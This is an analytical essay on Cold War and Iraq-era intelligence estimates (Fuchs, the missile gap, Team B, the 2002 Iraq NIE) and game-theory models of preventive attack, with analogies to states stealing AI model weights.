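Truman accepted the committee's report on 10 March. He instructed the AEC to prepare to produce hydrogen-bomb materials in quantity, approved a test of the basic principles and made the effort more urgent. The committee also told him that the essential tests could not be held sooner and might fail. If they failed, the new plants could make material for ordinary atomic bombs, so a wrong guess about the Soviets would not waste all the money.

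Hirsch and Mathews say that the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" this second decision, and the sequence of events supports them. But the decision changed less than Johnson's language suggests. Truman had already ordered the work in January. On 10 February the AEC's acting chairman, Sumner Pike, had told McMahon's committee that the agency planned to produce more material than it needed for tests, which stretched its orders a little. Smyth, who saw no new intelligence, also wanted explicit authority to prepare for production. The alarm over Fuchs led to a clear order for the AEC to do what it had started to plan.

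The order mattered for its effect on production, because making tritium meant making less plutonium. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have used the same neutrons to make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. During the spring the AEC chose a new type of reactor and asked the chemical company du Pont to take on the project. It also indefinitely postponed a reactor that General Electric had hoped would lead to civilian nuclear power, partly because it needed the company's staff for weapons work. The Korean War, which began in June, would probably have loosened budgets anyway, so Loper's memorandum may have advanced the production effort by only a few months.

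The discovery also strained relations with America's allies. On 13 March Johnson proposed that the United States buy South African uranium outside the agency it shared with Britain and Canada. He had concluded from the Fuchs case that the country should rely on itself as far as possible. The AEC and Secretary of State Dean Acheson disliked the idea, and in April Johnson agreed to let the joint negotiations continue.

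### How far the Soviets had really got

Los Alamos soon found that the design Fuchs knew, the Super of 1946, would not work. It was a cylinder of liquid deuterium that an atomic bomb would ignite at one end, with the burning then spreading to the other. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that the design needed far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Ulam and the physicist Enrico Fermi then found that even if the fuel ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced it.

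Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret 1952 history of the hydrogen bomb project that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong, and that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information would have failed in the same way. Ulam and Teller devised the design that worked in early 1951, almost five years after Fuchs left Los Alamos. It uses the energy of an atomic bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel, which then burns much more efficiently.

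Hirsch and Mathews relied heavily on Bethe's history and wrote before the Soviet archives opened, so their account is good evidence of what Fuchs knew when he left Los Alamos, but weaker evidence of what Moscow received from him or made of it.

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Bethe chaired the committee that studied the debris from a Soviet test in August 1953 and concluded that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

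| American estimate | What the estimate gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible Soviet atomic bomb, 1948 | mid-1950 | August 1949, about 10 months earlier |
| Most probable Soviet atomic bomb, 1948 | mid-1953 | August 1949, almost 4 years earlier |
| Most the Soviets could have achieved on the hydrogen bomb, February 1950 | level with the Americans or ahead | first true test in 1955, 3 years after the American one |

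The last row gives a maximum, which is supposed to exceed the truth, so it is not an error in the same sense as the first. The mistake was to plan as if the maximum were the best estimate, and some officials were still doing so two years later. In 1952, before the American test, acting Secretary of Defense Foster called for a larger hydrogen-bomb programme. He wrote in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the United States could "only assume" that Soviet work might have advanced as far as its own. Bethe wrote his history that May partly to correct the belief that Fuchs's information could have led the Soviets straight to a usable weapon.

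Both the forecast of 1948 and the alarm of 1950 grew out of ignorance about Soviet laboratories and factories. Hillenkoetter relied on American experience and underestimated the pace of Soviet work, while Loper considered everything Fuchs might have told the Soviets and allowed for faster progress than they had made. Fuchs's confession did justify some increase in the estimate, since he had passed on real secrets. But the first Soviet bomb had also just surprised officials, and few of them wanted to be surprised again. *NSC 68* warned that if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first, the risk of an attack on the United States would greatly increase. An overestimate therefore looked like the less dangerous mistake, as it did again in the later disputes over Soviet bombers and missiles.

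American officials learned more from each Soviet test because the debris drifted beyond Soviet borders. The 1949 samples showed them that the Soviets had a bomb, and revealed a good deal about its type and how it had been made. The 1953 samples showed what the Soviets still lacked. Debris was less useful for counting bombs, and after the 1953 test Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, still reported significant uncertainty about Soviet stockpiles and production, according to the Eisenhower Foundation.

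Debris could also help the other side. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that Soviet scientists learned from debris of the American test of 1952 that the fuel had been compressed. Bethe thought this likely but could not prove it. If the Soviets did learn this, the United States revealed the central idea of its best weapon by testing it, much as the NSA probably let Buckeye capture tools by attacking a network the group was watching.

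### Blueprints and finished products

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union knowledge, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium itself. That work took up the four years between the end of the war and its bomb test. If Fuchs saved it one or two years, the project would otherwise have taken five or six, so the theft shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

The time a state needs to get a weapon can be written as

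T = R + B

where R is the time it takes to learn how to make the weapon and B is the time it takes to build the plants and produce the first one. Stolen knowledge can shorten R, but most of B remains. That was why Hillenkoetter was right to base his ceiling for the stockpile on Soviet uranium, even though his dates were wrong. It was also why Loper's maximum was so demanding. Even a perfect design for a hydrogen bomb would have left the Soviets with years of construction.

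Model weights are the product of a company's research, data centre construction and training. A state that steals them and already has suitable computers can skip both R and nearly all of B, and may have a first copy running within days. Assuming in 1950 that the Soviets had already turned stolen ideas into a weapon meant ignoring years of work they still had to do, but a planner who assumes that a rival is already using a stolen model ignores very little. The rival's first use of the model is also harder to detect than a nuclear test because it leaves no debris in the air.

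## The missile gap and the dispute over worst-case estimates

In the late 1950s American officials again had to judge a Soviet weapon they could not see, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), although this time no theft was involved. An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviet Union first tested one in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had no defence against ICBMs. It relied mainly on bombers to retaliate, and enough Soviet missiles could destroy those bombers on the ground at their unprotected bases. Americans came to call the Soviet lead they feared the "missile gap".

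American analysts had just been through a similar scare about bombers. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American forecasts from 1955 to 1957 predicted that the Soviets would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but they never had more than 150, plus about 50 converted into tankers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had helped to correct the mistake by 1958, but this did not make analysts more sceptical about missiles. They presumed that Moscow had cut back its bombers to build missiles, according to a 1968 review released in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

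### The forecasts and the count

In December 1957 the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the CIA's estimates, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* that analysts had produced the early figures by picking round numbers, such as 100 and 500, and working out the earliest date by which the Soviets could reach them. They had not decided whether the Soviets were running a crash programme at all. The figures were therefore maximums, like General Loper's 1950 estimate of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The estimates were secret, but politicians learned some of their conclusions and used them in public arguments. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

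By 1960 the agencies were also stating what they actually expected. The figures below count launchers ready to fire and come from three sources: the August 1960 estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*; CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); and the revised estimate of September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

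| Agency | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1963 | Estimate in September 1961 of the current force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | about 50 |
| State Department and Joint Staff | 150 to 200, near the top | 400 to 700 | 10 to 25 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | 10 to 25 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number | 4 | at most 209 | 4 |

Even the Army and the Navy, which came closest, had forecast more than ten times the true number of Soviet ICBMs for 1961. The Soviets had found their first ICBM too bulky to deploy widely and had decided to wait for a better one.

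Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, made measuring the gap his first task. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he says he concluded after three or four weeks that the gap was in America's favour. As he remembered it, the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, and both sides carried most of theirs on bombers. He told reporters about his conclusion, believing the conversation was off the record, and newspapers published it that afternoon.

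### Why the estimates were so high and so far apart

The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests, because American radar and other sensors could follow missiles in flight, but very little about production or deployment. In August 1960 they could not identify any operational launch site away from the test ranges. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers because the weapon was so dangerous and defence planners needed them.

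They also decided that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not mean there were none. This was reasonable while American cameras had photographed only a small part of the Soviet Union. But they hardly changed their forecasts as further searches found nothing. In April 1960 a group of specialists from several agencies reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. Four months later the CIA still forecast 400 launchers for mid-1963. The Army's intelligence chief correctly objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

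US agencies also drew opposite conclusions from a long pause in Soviet ICBM testing in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the Soviets had finished development and were already deploying missiles, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought they had run into technical trouble. By 1961 it was clear that the second view was right.

Analysts had little to observe, so they estimated what the Soviets could produce and what the Soviets ought to want. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces forecasts of up to 500 new missiles a year to assumptions based on American industry. For the August 1960 estimate, analysts also calculated how many ICBMs the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases. Small changes in the assumptions altered the answer so much that the analysts admitted they could not rely on it.

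Soviet leaders encouraged the high figures. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which made a weak force look strong. But American analysts could not assume he was lying. In January 1960 he said the Soviet armed forces had about 3.6 million men. The American estimate was 4.3 million, but a new study by all the agencies found that he was substantially correct.

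That study also gives the best evidence on institutional motives. Each American service supplied a new figure for its Soviet counterpart, and the combined total was even higher than before. When the CIA asked for detailed justifications, the services often had none. A high estimate of Soviet forces helped each service argue for money. In the missile dispute, the Air Force had the most to gain from a high number because it operated America's bombers and land-based missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with it for funds. The services' estimates fit those interests, but that doesn't prove they were dishonest. McNamara thought the Air Force had misread the data in good faith. An officer who expects the worst of an enemy may sincerely find the more frightening interpretation more convincing.

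### Insurance against missiles the Soviets might build

The 1961 photographs settled how many ICBMs the Soviets had, but not how many they would build. The United States went ahead with a force that by 1967 included 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines.

In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara said that when he took office, the Soviets had few ICBMs but had the technology and factories to build many more. The United States could not be sure that they wouldn't, so it built Minuteman and Polaris missiles as insurance. He said that with better information, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. He still defended the decision as "necessitated by a lack of accurate information", as quoted by Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

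In the published part of his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara said that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons of about that size or larger, so fewer than one in five had to survive a surprise attack and reach their targets to do that damage. McNamara wanted so large a margin because he thought security depended on planning for "a worst plausible case".

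His account probably overstates the role of uncertainty. Kennedy had promised to close the missile gap, and the Air Force wanted more Minutemen than it got. A much smaller programme would have been hard to defend in Washington even with perfect intelligence.

The Soviet force had 209 launchers in the mid-1960s, almost 700 by mid-1967, 1,371 in 1970 and 1,601 in 1975. Former Soviet officials interviewed for the Pentagon said they had built so many ICBMs because they believed the United States wanted to keep its lead, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They did not feel safe even after they had more ICBMs than the Americans, because they thought American intentions were aggressive. McNamara says the United States could never have disarmed the Soviet Union in a first strike,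 but that some Strategic Air Command officers had wanted a plan for one, so the Soviet fear had some basis.

This looks like the security dilemma, and McNamara described it in similar terms. *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967) records his warning of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", in which an American missile defence would lead Moscow to build more missiles to overcome it. But the Soviets were reacting to more than the extra Minutemen. They were already far behind in 1961, mostly because of American bombers, and they had to back down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They would probably have built a large force even if McNamara had bought half as many missiles. The former officials also had reason to describe their own build-up as a response to someone else's.

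### Wohlstetter's objection

In 1974, Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, reported in the journal *Foreign Policy* that American forecasts of Soviet missile deployment after the missile gap had often been too low. He used this finding to attack the assumption of many critics of American policy that Washington always overestimated the Soviets and then armed against the exaggerated threat. Garthoff's figures for ICBM launchers, taken from the declassified estimates, support his finding.

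| Year of estimate | Forecast for | Range forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | mid-1969 | 400 to 700 | 858 |
| 1964 | mid-1970 | 400 to 700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1975 | 500 to 1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | mid-1976 | 800 to 1,200 | 1,601 |

In all four cases the true number was above the top of the range. The Air Force also guessed too low, although a large Soviet force would still have helped its budget. In 1964 it dissented from the official forecast for 1970 and gave its own range of 600 to 900.

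In the mid-1960s, analysts could count Soviet launchers from satellite photographs, and their figures for the current year and the next one or two were accurate. But they misjudged Soviet intentions. They assumed that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and in 1964 they wrote that they did not expect Moscow to try to match the American total. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also said it wanted only deterrence and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. The analysts may have been wary of predicting large numbers after the embarrassment of 1961, when they had overestimated the Soviet missile force by a factor of 40.

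Some of Wohlstetter's opponents rejected even the pattern. A reply in The New York Review of Books argued that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the official worst case, and that pessimistic officials often treated the worst case as the probable one. The second point is fair, but the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s contradict the first.

The implications of the low forecasts for arms races are less clear. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group that built on Wohlstetter's work, objects that critics use the idea of action and reaction to blame the United States for Soviet weapons. The timing gives this objection some support. The United States stopped adding missiles and bombers in 1967, but the Soviets continued until their combined total was larger. If they had only been reacting to American numbers, they might have stopped sooner.

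But the Americans had changed how they competed. They began putting several independently targeted warheads on each missile, and in 1980 they still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviets' 6,000. The Soviet build-up also came just after an American one. The United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972. Garthoff says that American analysts rarely considered that Soviet plans might depend on American ones. An analyst who leaves out a rival's reaction will forecast too few missiles, so Wohlstetter's finding is compatible with McNamara's account of why the Soviets built them.

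### Team B

The low forecasts damaged the CIA's reputation, and in 1976 its critics got a chance to write their own. Members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the official estimates were too complacent. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to give outside experts the same secret data that the CIA's analysts used. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the main panel, known as Team B. Its members already took a pessimistic view of Soviet aims.

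Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and might expect to achieve a usable military superiority within ten years. It predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It also expected a mobile system for shooting down missiles, which the Soviets never fielded. It saw no sign that economic problems would limit the Soviet build-up, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and would keep it slow for nine years. Ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

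American agencies had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them. The Team B panel considered this ominous, since the work might be secret, but no such threat appeared. A planner who treats a lack of evidence as a sign that the rival has hidden a weapon will be alarmed whatever the search finds.

Garthoff writes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. He is not a neutral judge, since he had worked on the CIA's estimates and helped negotiate the arms-control agreements that Team B's members distrusted. Pipes maintained that the panel had been right about its main subject, Soviet strategy. He was partly right, because Soviet plans for a war, if one came, were offensive. But those plans did not show that Soviet leaders wanted to start a war, and there was much evidence that they wanted to avoid a nuclear one. Team B also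 made predictions about weapons that proved wrong, whatever Soviet leaders intended.

The official analysts made some of the same mistakes. Team B had overestimated the accuracy of the newest Soviet ICBMs, and the CIA did the same from 1977 to 1980, after some unusually good Soviet tests. Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, during which a Soviet strike could destroy their land-based missiles. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) finds that the Soviet force never had that capability. In every year from 1974 to 1986, American analysts also overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces, after having underestimated it in the 1960s.

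### What satellites could count

In 1960, American analysts overestimated one Soviet missile force and underestimated another. They expected hundreds of ICBMs that did not exist, yet thought the Soviets would stop at about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. The Soviets built 709. The analysts worried most about weapons that could reach America and assumed Moscow had the same priorities. British analysts, working from much the same intelligence, estimated the ICBMs more accurately but did poorly on the medium-range missiles.

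Analysts sometimes estimated too high and sometimes too low, depending on their assumptions, their previous mistake and what they could observe, so worst-case thinking does not make every estimate too high. Observation did the most to narrow their disagreements, as the September 1961 estimate shows.

By then analysts had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, and they had good coverage of just over half the area where such sites were likely. At eight launchers per complex, the Air Force's forecast of 200 launchers would have required 25 complexes, and the CIA's forecast of 150 about 19. If the sites were scattered at random and each had an even chance of being seen, the chance of seeing five or fewer was about 0.2% under the Air Force's forecast and about 3% under the CIA's, so neither forecast was still plausible. The Air Force's revised figure of 50 launchers required only six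 or seven complexes, and analysts could not rule it out until they had further photographs. President Johnson said in 1967 that space photography alone had been worth ten times the cost of the space programme, because "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has".

This method works because a missile force has to be large to be dangerous. If there are n sites and a search covers a share c of the places where they could be, the chance of missing all of them is

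(1 − c)ⁿ

A search that covers half of a country has a one in two chance of missing a single missile site, but only about a one in 34 million chance of missing all of 25 sites. A stolen AI model is like the single site, because the thief needs only one copy. The victim also cannot search anything close to half the computers in a rival state. Analysts can use satellite images to count the rival's data centres, but not the copies of a model inside them.

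## Iraq in 2003 and the theory of war over hidden weapons

American intelligence mistakes about Iraq preceded a war, whereas those about Soviet missiles mostly cost money. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Scholars have since used the case to study when a state will attack a rival over weapons it cannot see.

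### The estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, when Washington was already debating military action, several members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a national intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later inquiry, notes that the intelligence agencies had never before produced an estimate devoted to that subject. They finished it within weeks.

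According to the declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They thought Iraq would need until 2007 to 2009 to make its own fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs. If it got the material abroad, it could have a bomb in several months to a year. A planner therefore had to worry that a single hidden purchase would save Iraq years of work.

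The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but much less evidence than that confidence suggests. They put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes while admitting that they had little specific information about it. They inferred a hidden force of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles from gaps in the accounts Iraq had given to United Nations (UN) inspectors. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the weapons programmes. This suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had hidden a great deal before the Gulf War of 1991. But it meant that the agencies, like Team B in 1976, could learn little from a search that found nothing.

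The main dissent came from the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR. It agreed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but saw no compelling case that he had restarted a full programme to build them, and it refused to guess when he might succeed. Most agencies relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes as evidence, because they thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. INR thought they were for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested the tubes in ways that suited rockets better, and had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. The Department of Energy's experts also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, although the department still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. INR called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

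The Air Force, which had given the highest figures in the missile dispute, thought Iraq was building drones mainly for reconnaissance, while the other agencies thought they were probably for spreading biological agents. No agency recorded a dissent from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The public learned less about these doubts. A public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opened with the same claims but without the words "We judge". It also left out a sentence in which the agencies admitted they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

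### What the searchers found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team under Charles Duelfer, searched the country, read captured documents and questioned former officials. It published its report in 2004, and the key findings begin under the heading *Regime Strategic Intent*.

| Judgement of October 2002 | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons | High | It destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; only a few old, abandoned munitions remained |
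| Iraq has biological weapons | High | It appears to have destroyed them in 1991 and 1992, and it abandoned the programme in late 1995 |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN limit of 150 km | High | Correct; the UN banned one type in February 2003 |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet, but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | It had no weapon and had made no concerted effort to restart the programme it ended in 1991 |

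The group could not examine every munitions depot, and many prisoners avoided saying anything that might lead to prosecution. But it inspected the sites most likely to hold chemical weapons, and found innocent explanations for activity that analysts had thought suspicious before the war.

The intelligence agencies were closer to the truth about Saddam's intentions. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted to rebuild his weapons once the UN lifted its economic sanctions, and that Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Planners therefore had better grounds to fear what Iraq might do by 2010 than to fear the weapons it was thought to have in 2003.

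### Why Saddam left doubt standing

Proving that Iraq had no such weapons could have helped Saddam, but he didn't do so, partly because of Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. In June 2004, as a prisoner, he told the FBI agent George Piro that Iraq could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran. According to the Mail & Guardian, he also thought that UN inspectors would have shown the Iranians where they could do Iraq the most damage.

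A defeated ruler has reasons to describe his failures as strategy, and one of the interviews remains entirely secret, according to the National Security Archive, which published them. But Duelfer's team also concluded that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that the team had found that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons. One of those officers could have given an American spy an honest but wrong answer.

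*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes Saddam as having less control over events. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, so admitting more made the UN less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraqi leaders struggled to choose between the two, and their poor control over subordinates made the problem worse. In 1995, for example, Iraq admitted that it had hidden some Scud-type missiles after the war, but said it had destroyed them by late 1991. That was probably true, but Iraq had destroyed them without UN supervision, so inspectors could not verify it and became more suspicious.

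Saddam may have wanted to keep Iran guessing about his weapons and also lacked the proof to convince inspectors that he had disarmed. If he had cared only about Iran, he would not have let the inspectors return in November 2002.

### When doubt can replace weapons

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use game theory to ask when deliberate ambiguity about weapons benefits a weak state, and whether it can also benefit a strong one. In their model, a small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack.

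The small power doesn't know what kind of big power it faces. A dove will never attack, and a hawk will attack whether or not the small power has weapons. An opportunist will attack a country it knows to be unarmed but leave an armed one alone. The big power doesn't know whether the small power's leader is "crazy", which in the model means he might, for example, share his weapons with terrorists. There is a small chance that he is.

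Some invented numbers show why doubt can reduce arming. Suppose the small power loses 100 if it is attacked while unarmed and 60 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons programme costs 8 and works half the time. If everyone can see the result, the big power has a 50% chance of attacking an unarmed country and a 20% chance of attacking an armed one. A successful programme therefore reduces the small power's expected loss from 50 to 12. Since the programme succeeds only half the time, its expected benefit is 19, which is still more than its cost of 8, so the small power pursues it.

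If nobody can see the result, the big power must treat armed and unarmed countries alike. Suppose it attacks with 35% probability. Weapons now help only if an attack comes, so a successful programme saves 14, and the programme as a whole is worth 7. That is less than it costs, so the small power prefers to bluff. Bluffing can't work every time, because opportunists would stop believing small powers if they never armed. In the model, small powers arm just often enough to keep opportunists in doubt.

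Leaders who do have weapons also keep quiet. If one revealed his arsenal, the big power would suspect he was the crazy type and might attack.

Baliga and Sjöström conclude that forcing inspections on a small power can make it more likely to arm, since it can no longer protect itself by leaving others unsure whether it is armed. Hawks and doves have already decided what to do, so inspections cannot help them. Opportunists want the information, but if weapons are expensive enough, even they are better off without it, because the small power is much less likely to arm when it can leave them in doubt.

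The model explains Saddam's bluff towards Iran better than it explains the American invasion. Its big powers make the mistake of attacking a country that turns out to be armed, but Iraq turned out not to be. Baliga and Sjöström briefly describe a type that fits Washington's stated reasons, a "tough dove", which would leave an unarmed country alone but attack an armed one if its leader might be crazy. Doubt about whether a country is armed may therefore provoke a tough dove, even though it deters an opportunist. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country that faces one adversary tempted by its weakness and another alarmed by its growing strength. Whether ambiguity makes sense for that country depends on how hawkish its adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Saddam was in much the same position, and he thought Iran was the greater danger.

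### Attacking without proof

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, start from the fear behind preventive attacks, which is that a rival will become stronger later. Many theories explain these attacks by economic growth that nobody controls, but Debs and Monteiro observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment. A rival chooses to invest, so other states can try to deter it from doing so.

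The rival first decides whether to arm, but any new weapons take time to become usable. During that time, the other state sees whatever its intelligence can find and decides whether to attack. If it waits and the rival was arming, it will face a stronger opponent.

There is no war when a state can fully see its rival's investment in weapons. The rival knows that if it armed, it would be attacked before the weapons were ready, so it does not arm, and the state has no reason to attack. If the investment may go undetected, the rival can hope to finish in secret and present its new strength as an accomplished fact. The state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming.

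In a much simplified version, let p be the probability that the rival is secretly arming, L the loss the state expects if the arming succeeds, and C the cost of an attack. The attack prevents an expected loss of p × L, so it pays if

p > C / L

Suppose a government would lose 20 by attacking and 50 by leaving a guilty rival alone. Under this rule, it attacks if it thinks the chance of guilt is above 40%, so it will sometimes attack a rival it thinks is probably innocent.

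Whether the threat deters the rival depends on the chance of detection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival would gain 30 from arming secretly if it succeeded and lose 60 if it were attacked. If the other state attacks only with proof and finds it with probability d, the rival can expect to gain from arming only if (1 − d) × 30 is greater than d × 60, which means that d must be below one third. If d is higher, the threat is enough to keep the peace.

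If it is lower, the rival is tempted to arm, and the other state is tempted to attack on suspicion. Neither can settle on a fixed policy. If the other state always attacked, the rival would gain nothing by arming, but if the rival never armed, the other state would have no reason to attack. So the rival arms some of the time, the other state attacks some of the time, and the probability of hidden arming stays at the threshold. With a threshold of 40%, 60 out of 100 attacks made without proof would hit a rival that was not arming.

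Mistaken attacks become more likely when attacks are less costly or more effective. If the cost fell to 10, the threshold would fall to 20%, and 80 of 100 attacks made at that threshold would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their full model, where more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming.

### Does the model explain Iraq?

Debs and Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory. The October 2002 intelligence estimate partly fits it. Agencies that had high confidence in Iraq's chemical and biological weapons would have put p far above 40%. But many Americans most feared that Saddam would give such weapons to terrorists, and the agencies had low confidence in their ability to judge whether he would share them with al-Qa'ida even in desperation. They also thought Iraq would probably try to attack the American homeland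 if Saddam believed his regime was about to fall, so an invasion could cause part of the loss it was meant to prevent. If war does 10 more in damage when the rival is armed, attacking is worthwhile only when 50p is greater than 20 + 10p, which raises the threshold from 40% to 50%.

Nobody can measure the probability p precisely either. Friedman (2019) argues in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics are also the most subjective. If honest analysts could put p anywhere between 25% and 60%, they could still disagree about whether it exceeds a threshold of 40%.

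The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose p is 50%, so an immediate attack seems worthwhile, and further inspections would catch 80% of real programmes. Attacking now means a loss of 20. If the government waits and attacks only when inspectors find something, it has a 40% chance of losing 20 and a 10% chance of losing 50, which makes an expected loss of 13. Waiting is better unless the delay itself adds a loss of more than 7. The US government had this option because inspectors were working in Iraq from November 2002. Officials could reply that Iraq had fooled inspectors before, and that American troops could not stay in the Gulf indefinitely.

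*Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises older models in which states know how power will shift. When states must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and keep revising their estimates, war is less likely than those models predict. Debs and Monteiro allow for uncertainty about whether a rival is arming, but the loss L in the simple rule is still a known number, and American leaders had no such number for Iraq.

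The most serious objection is that Washington may have had other reasons for the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians and political scientists into two schools. The security school thinks the war's main purpose was to protect the United States from Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists. The hegemony school thinks the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance, which for some of its members included spreading liberal democracy. On a related view, Washington wanted to defeat Saddam to demonstrate its strength after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

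If the hegemony school is right, the United States was closer to the hawk in Baliga and Sjöström's model, and no inspection could have prevented the war. The order of events gives this view some support, since senators asked for the estimate after the debate about war had already begun. But officials had received earlier reports on Iraq's weapons and may have sincerely feared those weapons. Washington also went to war before the inspectors had finished, but a frightened government that distrusted inspections would have done the same. Iraq therefore shows that a country can be attacked over weapons it does not have, but it is weak evidence that governments compare probabilities with a threshold.

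### Attacking a rival that may have stolen weights

The threshold assumes that an attack removes the whole danger, as does Baliga and Sjöström's model. They say in a footnote that an attack that only reduced the threat would complicate the model without adding new insights. With stolen model weights, however, an attack would normally only reduce the threat. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but the thief may have copies of the files elsewhere, which the attacker can neither recall nor count.

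If an attack prevents only a share e of the loss, it pays when

p > C / (e × L)

With a cost of 20 and a loss of 50, the threshold rises from 40% to 80% if the attack prevents half the loss instead of all of it. The table uses a loss of 50 throughout.

| Share of the loss prevented | Threshold if the attack costs 10 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 75% | 27% | 53% | 80% |
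| 50% | 40% | 80% | never pays |
| 25% | 80% | never pays | never pays |

Where an attack is never worthwhile, even proof of the theft would not justify it. A higher threshold also means fewer mistakes. In the simplified game, with a threshold of 80%, 20 rather than 60 of every 100 attacks without proof hit an innocent rival.

The size of e depends on what the victim fears. Destroying the rival's largest data centres could prevent most of the loss if the rival needs thousands of copies to do research, but almost none of it if a small cluster in a basement is enough to find flaws in a few important programs.

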